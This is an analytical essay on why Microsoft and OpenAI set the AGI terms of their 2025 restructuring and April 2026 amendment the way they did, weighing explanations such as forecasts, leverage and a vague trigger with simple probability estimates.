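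If both companies took the possibility of AGI before 2032 seriously, they would probably have given the panel detailed rules, because they would have expected to use it. OpenAI would probably have demanded a lot in return for post-AGI rights and insisted that Microsoft's research rights end at AGI, when OpenAI's methods would be most valuable. It would probably also have been reluctant to give up the remaining AGI conditions six months later.

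The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* doubts that the companies took the milestone seriously, calling it "mostly smoke and mirrors" because both chief executives had dismissed AGI as a concept and neither company had published a standard for it. But billions of dollars depended on the milestone, and an executive who finds a word useless for research can still care about a contract that contains it.

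Nadella's remark to investors that he did not expect AGI any time soon is a more serious objection. If he meant it, Microsoft did not expect AGI within a few years. But it could still have thought AGI unlikely but possible, and even a small chance would have made post-AGI rights worth negotiating over. At an annual hazard rate of 0.01, the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 is 7 percent, and Microsoft's expected access to post-AGI models is about a quarter of a year. If a full year of access were worth $20 billion, the rights would be worth about $5 billion.

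The explanation is therefore very plausible if "real weight" means a chance of a few percent, but then we can infer little from it about when the companies expected AGI. If "real weight" means that both companies thought AGI more likely than not by 2032, the post-AGI rights are not enough evidence for the explanation.

Microsoft may have stood to gain more from AGI through its shares in OpenAI than through its licence. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* points out that the new shares have no profit cap. *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a calculation by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who used the economist Anton Korinek's models of AGI to value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion. Under the old profit caps, Microsoft would have received less than 1 percent of that. Its 27 percent stake would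 be worth about $8.3 trillion, so even a 1 percent chance of this outcome would add $83 billion to the stake's value.

Mowshowitz calls the calculation "deeply silly" as a way of valuing the company. The shares were also attractive without AGI, since they were worth about $135 billion in October 2025, more than the $92 billion return Microsoft had been targeting under the caps. Microsoft's wish for ordinary shares is therefore no better evidence of its AGI forecast than its wish for a longer licence.

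### Protection against a premature declaration

Microsoft could also have thought AGI was distant and worried that OpenAI would claim it anyway. Futurism, citing Wall Street Journal reporting from before the deal, writes that Nadella doubted anyone could achieve AGI, while Altman believed OpenAI was close to being able to declare it. If Nadella had those doubts, he would have expected any declaration in the next few years to be false.

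In *OpenAI Gets Their Cake and Microsoft Gets Their Stake*, a commentary from the day of the announcement, Siegler adds that OpenAI's repeated hints about AGI had clearly annoyed Nadella. Siegler also notes that the board that could declare AGI was no longer the one Microsoft had dealt with in 2019, and that its new members came from completely different backgrounds.

This explanation accounts well for the panel. A company that believes AGI is far away has good reason to want outside experts to check any claim that AGI has been reached, because it expects them to reject the claim.

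The post-AGI rights seem harder to explain, because Microsoft would never have needed them if AGI was distant and the panel was competent. But they could insure Microsoft against a mistake by the panel, which is more likely with a definition this vague. If Microsoft saw a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would declare AGI too early, and a 20 percent chance that the panel would then wrongly agree, the chance of a mistaken verification would be 6 percent. If losing access to new models would cost Microsoft $100 billion, the rights would be worth $6 billion as insurance, even to someone certain that AGI would not arrive before 2032.

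Nor did these rights make the panel unnecessary, because an unchecked false declaration could still have ended the revenue share.

The early end of research rights also fits. Under the constant-hazard model, ending these rights at AGI instead of at the end of 2030 costs Microsoft, on average,

5.18 − (1 − exp(−5.18h)) / h

years of access. That is about seven months at h = 0.05 and almost two years at h = 0.20. If Microsoft believed the lower rate and OpenAI the higher one, Microsoft would have accepted the condition cheaply and OpenAI would have valued it highly. Microsoft also gave up nothing new by accepting it, since the old contract had apparently ended its rights to all new technology at AGI.

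The April amendment is harder to explain this way. A sceptical Microsoft would have welcomed the removal of the last AGI conditions, but it had little reason to concede much for it, because the panel already protected it against most false claims. Yet it accepted a cap on the revenue share, which costs it more the later AGI arrives. Microsoft's other gains in April, including the end of its own payments to OpenAI, may have made up for this.

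### The price of Microsoft's consent

OpenAI could not recapitalize without Microsoft, and it was short of time. According to Field, OpenAI would have lost as much as $10 billion if it had not restructured by New Year's Eve. Tom's Hardware writes that the agreement unlocked $30 billion from SoftBank, which is probably the whole investment rather than the part at risk. On this explanation, Microsoft got better AGI terms because it could demand them.

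Siegler had made this argument six weeks earlier, when the companies announced their memorandum. He wrote that Microsoft seemed to have the stronger bargaining position, and predicted that the AGI clause would remain in a modified form, that Microsoft would become free to pursue AGI, and that it would keep some access to OpenAI's technology beyond 2030. All three predictions proved correct. Siegler based them on what Microsoft reportedly wanted and how badly OpenAI needed its approval, not on a forecast of when AGI would arrive. The main AGI terms were therefore predictable from the bargaining situation alone.

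thezvi reaches a similar conclusion, describing a broad negotiation in which every term traded off against the others. Mowshowitz thinks the zone of possible agreement, meaning the range of deals that both sides would prefer to no deal, was very wide because OpenAI "really needed to make a deal". Suppose Microsoft would have accepted any package worth at least $120 billion to it, and OpenAI would have agreed to one worth up to $200 billion to Microsoft. The final terms could have landed anywhere in that $80 billion range without either company changing its mind about AGI.

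Mowshowitz also suspects that Microsoft got extra shares. If Microsoft held 32.5 percent of OpenAI before the nonprofit received its 26 percent, he reasons, its stake should have fallen to about 24 percent (0.325 × 0.74), not 27. But he probably misread the announcement, in which the companies attributed the drop from 32.5 to 27 percent to new funding. The 32.5 percent figure is also close to the 33 percent that Siegler estimated a year earlier, well before the deadline. If Microsoft's leverage got it anything unusual, it may have been the AGI terms rather than the shares.

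Both commentators doubt one part of the story, that investors would have walked away. Siegler points out that SoftBank had the right to invest at a $300 billion valuation while it was buying existing shares at a $500 billion valuation. Each $10 billion invested at the lower valuation would immediately have been worth about $16.7 billion on paper. Mowshowitz finds it absurd to think that earlier investors would have asked for their money back after the valuation had more than doubled.

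That weakens the deadline but leaves Microsoft with considerable leverage. OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent to issue ordinary shares, and a public offering would have been very difficult without them. According to Transformer, Altman said on the day of the agreement that OpenAI would probably have to go public to raise the money it needed. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also had to accept the new structure, and Siegler thought OpenAI wanted to finish before political scrutiny of AI's effects on mental health made their acceptance harder to get.

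Leverage explains how much Microsoft could get, but not why it asked for post-AGI rights. Marketing AI Institute, citing pre-deal reports by Bloomberg and TechCrunch, writes that Microsoft wanted to keep its access "even post-AGI" and might also take a larger stake. Microsoft could have asked for an even larger stake instead, so its request suggests that it placed some value on the rights, though not necessarily because it believed AGI was near. Marketing AI Institute notes that Azure, Office, GitHub and Copilot all depended on OpenAI's models, so any interruption would have been expensive.

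Microsoft also made concessions, which leverage alone would not predict. Zeus Kerravala, a technology analyst quoted by Nolan, called the loss of cloud exclusivity a "major concession". He thought Microsoft had still gained more than it lost, because it was already struggling to supply the computing power and had received "technological certainty and long-term IP access" in return. Investors apparently agreed, as Microsoft's shares rose 2 percent that day, adding roughly $80 billion to its value. But the increase reflects the whole deal, including the Azure order, so it doesn't show how much the AGI terms were worth.

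The early end of research rights fits poorly with the view that Microsoft dominated the negotiations, because a dominant Microsoft could have insisted on keeping those rights through 2030 whatever the panel decided. Either OpenAI wanted this term enough to give up something else for it, or Microsoft did not think it was worth fighting over.

Microsoft could no longer withhold its consent to the recapitalization once it had closed. If leverage determined the terms, the next amendment should have moved them in OpenAI's favour. In April 2026 OpenAI did gain a cap on its payments and the right to sell on every cloud. But Microsoft still had its exclusivity and could threaten to sue over Amazon, and it also gained from the amendment.

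### A trigger too vague to keep

Even if both companies had agreed on a date for AGI, they could have disagreed about whether a particular system qualified. The column in The Daily Star argues that a contractual dispute was "almost inevitable" because the agreement was opaque and so much money was at stake. It cites Google researchers who pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI's definition of AGI was neither concrete nor easy to observe. The columnist thinks the companies reached a deal in October probably because drawn-out negotiations could have left both worse off.

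This explanation fits almost any forecast of AGI, because the companies could dispute whether AGI had arrived even if it was not near. Both could therefore gain from a panel to settle such a dispute and from post-AGI rights that made the outcome less important.

The obvious difficulty is that the October 2025 terms left much vague. Several still depended on AGI, and the panel had no published rules. Siegler doubted that experts could define something that the rest of the world, including the AI companies, could not agree on. The Daily Star column also warned, before the April amendment, that there was still time and incentive for the dispute to resume.

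The companies may have run out of time. They had to agree on what the AGI condition was worth before they could replace it with a fixed date, and they had already been negotiating for nearly a year. On this view, the October agreement dealt with the most dangerous part of the clause, the threat to Microsoft's products, and left the financial terms to the April amendment.

The April announcement supports this account. OpenAI and Microsoft described the amendment as providing "Long-Term Clarity" and listed certainty among its aims. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft and OpenAI Update AI Partnership with New Business Terms* concludes that removing the AGI provisions eliminated "a major point of uncertainty". The terms are better evidence, because a fixed end date and a cap leave much less to argue about than a panel's verdict, whereas companies often describe a new contract as clearer than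 the old one.

There is less evidence that the vague clause deterred investors. OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion to $500 billion while the old terms were in force. Many of its investors may have liked the AGI clause, since a declaration would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft. They cared about the recapitalization mainly because they wanted ordinary shares. The uncertainty mattered more for the later public offering. The risk of a lawsuit therefore explains the October terms better than the fear of losing investors does.

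### Where the predictions differ

The table lists what an outsider should have expected under each explanation if it were the only one at work.

| Term | AGI possible before 2032 | Fear of a premature declaration | Microsoft's leverage | Vague trigger | Separates the explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Yes, with detailed rules | Yes, as Microsoft's main protection | Yes, if Microsoft wanted it | Yes, with clear criteria | No, but its unpublished rules might |
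| Post-AGI rights through 2032 | Yes, at a high price | Yes, as insurance against a mistaken panel | Yes, as a concession by OpenAI | Yes, to make the verdict matter less | Only if the price were public |
| Early end of research rights at AGI | Yes, to protect OpenAI's methods | Yes, because Microsoft expects to lose little | No, unless OpenAI paid for it | No, a fixed date would be simpler | Yes |
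| Removal of AGI conditions in April 2026 | No, unless AGI was close enough to disrupt contracts | Yes, but only at a low price | Unclear, though terms should favour OpenAI | Yes | Yes |

All four explanations predict the panel and the post-AGI rights, which received the most attention from commentators in October, so the research rights are more informative. If OpenAI had considered AGI before 2030 practically impossible, the AGI condition on those rights would have been useless to it, and a fixed date would have avoided a possible argument between the companies. OpenAI kept the condition even though it was under pressure to close the deal, which suggests that it assigned at least some probability to AGI before 2030. This is very weak evidence of Microsoft's view, since Microsoft might have accepted the condition because it expected that AGI would never trigger it.

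Habit could also explain the research term, because the old contract tied Microsoft's rights to AGI and lawyers often leave existing wording alone unless someone asks them to change it. But the companies rewrote this term, defining research and listing what it excluded, so they were not just copying the old contract.

The April amendment points most clearly to the problem of a vague trigger. *The Microsoft-OpenAI AGI Clause Is Dead. What Was It Doing?*, a post on the small personal blog monkfrom.earth, makes the bolder argument that the fixed dates and the payment cap show both companies planning for long, gradual and expensive growth rather than a sudden arrival of AGI. It adds that, during the previous year, the AI industry had stopped pricing AGI as an event.

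Fixed dates suit a company that expects gradual progress, but they also suit one that expects AGI soon and doesn't want its contracts to stop. Altman had given the second reason on CNBC two months earlier. The blog also lists the AGI clause's "contingent upside" among the things Microsoft gave up, but under the October terms AGI would have ended Microsoft's revenue share, so it was OpenAI that gave up a possible gain.

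Fear of a premature declaration is the only explanation that comes close to predicting all four terms on its own, but it doesn't easily explain what Microsoft conceded in April. A combination of explanations works better. OpenAI could have taken the possibility of AGI before 2030 seriously enough to keep the research condition, while Microsoft used its leverage to protect its products from any declaration, whether or not it was correct. Six months later, both could have decided that the remaining conditions caused more problems than they solved.

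### Why 2032

The 2032 end date may simply extend the existing contract rather than reflect a forecast of AGI. In January 2025 Microsoft wrote that the main elements of the partnership (its access to OpenAI's technology, the revenue share and the exclusivity of OpenAI's API) would remain in place "for the duration of our contract through 2030". Siegler therefore describes the end date in the October terms as a two-year extension.

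The rest of the October agreement supports this reading. Research rights kept 2030 as their latest possible end date, and Microsoft told investors that exclusivity did too. The companies seem to have started from the old contract and moved the date only for models and products. This explains their starting point but not why they added two years.

Microsoft's product plans may have determined the 2032 date. Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft AI had been working towards "self-sufficiency" for about a year, but would need several more years to be fully on the path to frontier AI. If that meant three to five years, Microsoft would have strong models of its own between late 2028 and late 2030. It would then have two to four years to move Copilot and its other products onto them before the licence expired. UBS estimated that the Azure order would end at about the same time as the licence.

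Goldman and Kahn's interview also contains evidence against this explanation. They write that Microsoft had been seeking to extend the partnership through 2030 to keep its early access to OpenAI's best models. If 2030 was late enough for Microsoft's AI team, its product plans did not require access until 2032. But the contract already ran through 2030, so Suleyman may have meant that Microsoft wanted to keep its access until then even if AGI came first. In that case, the AGI clause worried Microsoft more than the expiry date did.

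The evidence that the companies chose 2032 with AGI in mind is circumstantial. A licence through 2032 would cover AGI if it arrived within the five to seven years that Suleyman called plausible in 2024. But AGI forecasts vary so widely that almost any end date between 2028 and 2040 would match one of them, and neither company appears to have publicly connected the date to a forecast.

A fixed year is also a poor way to secure post-AGI models. If the panel had verified AGI in January 2030, Microsoft would have had three years of access to them, but only one month if verification had come at the end of November 2032. A company that cared mainly about AGI would have asked for a fixed period after verification, such as three years. OpenAI might have refused, because AGI in 2040 would then have given Microsoft rights until 2043, but a final cut-off date could have solved that. The published terms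 contain no period that starts with verification. The companies also kept 2032 when they removed the other AGI conditions in April 2026, which is consistent with its being an ordinary expiry date.

Letting Microsoft's rights survive AGI added more to its expected post-AGI access than extending them through 2032. Under the constant-hazard model, a licence that survived AGI but still ended in 2030 would give Microsoft an average of 0.6 years of post-AGI access at h = 0.05 and 2.0 years at h = 0.20. Extending the licence through 2032 raises these averages to 1.1 and 3.4 years. The inclusion of post-AGI models is therefore better evidence than the 2032 date that the negotiators were thinking about AGI.
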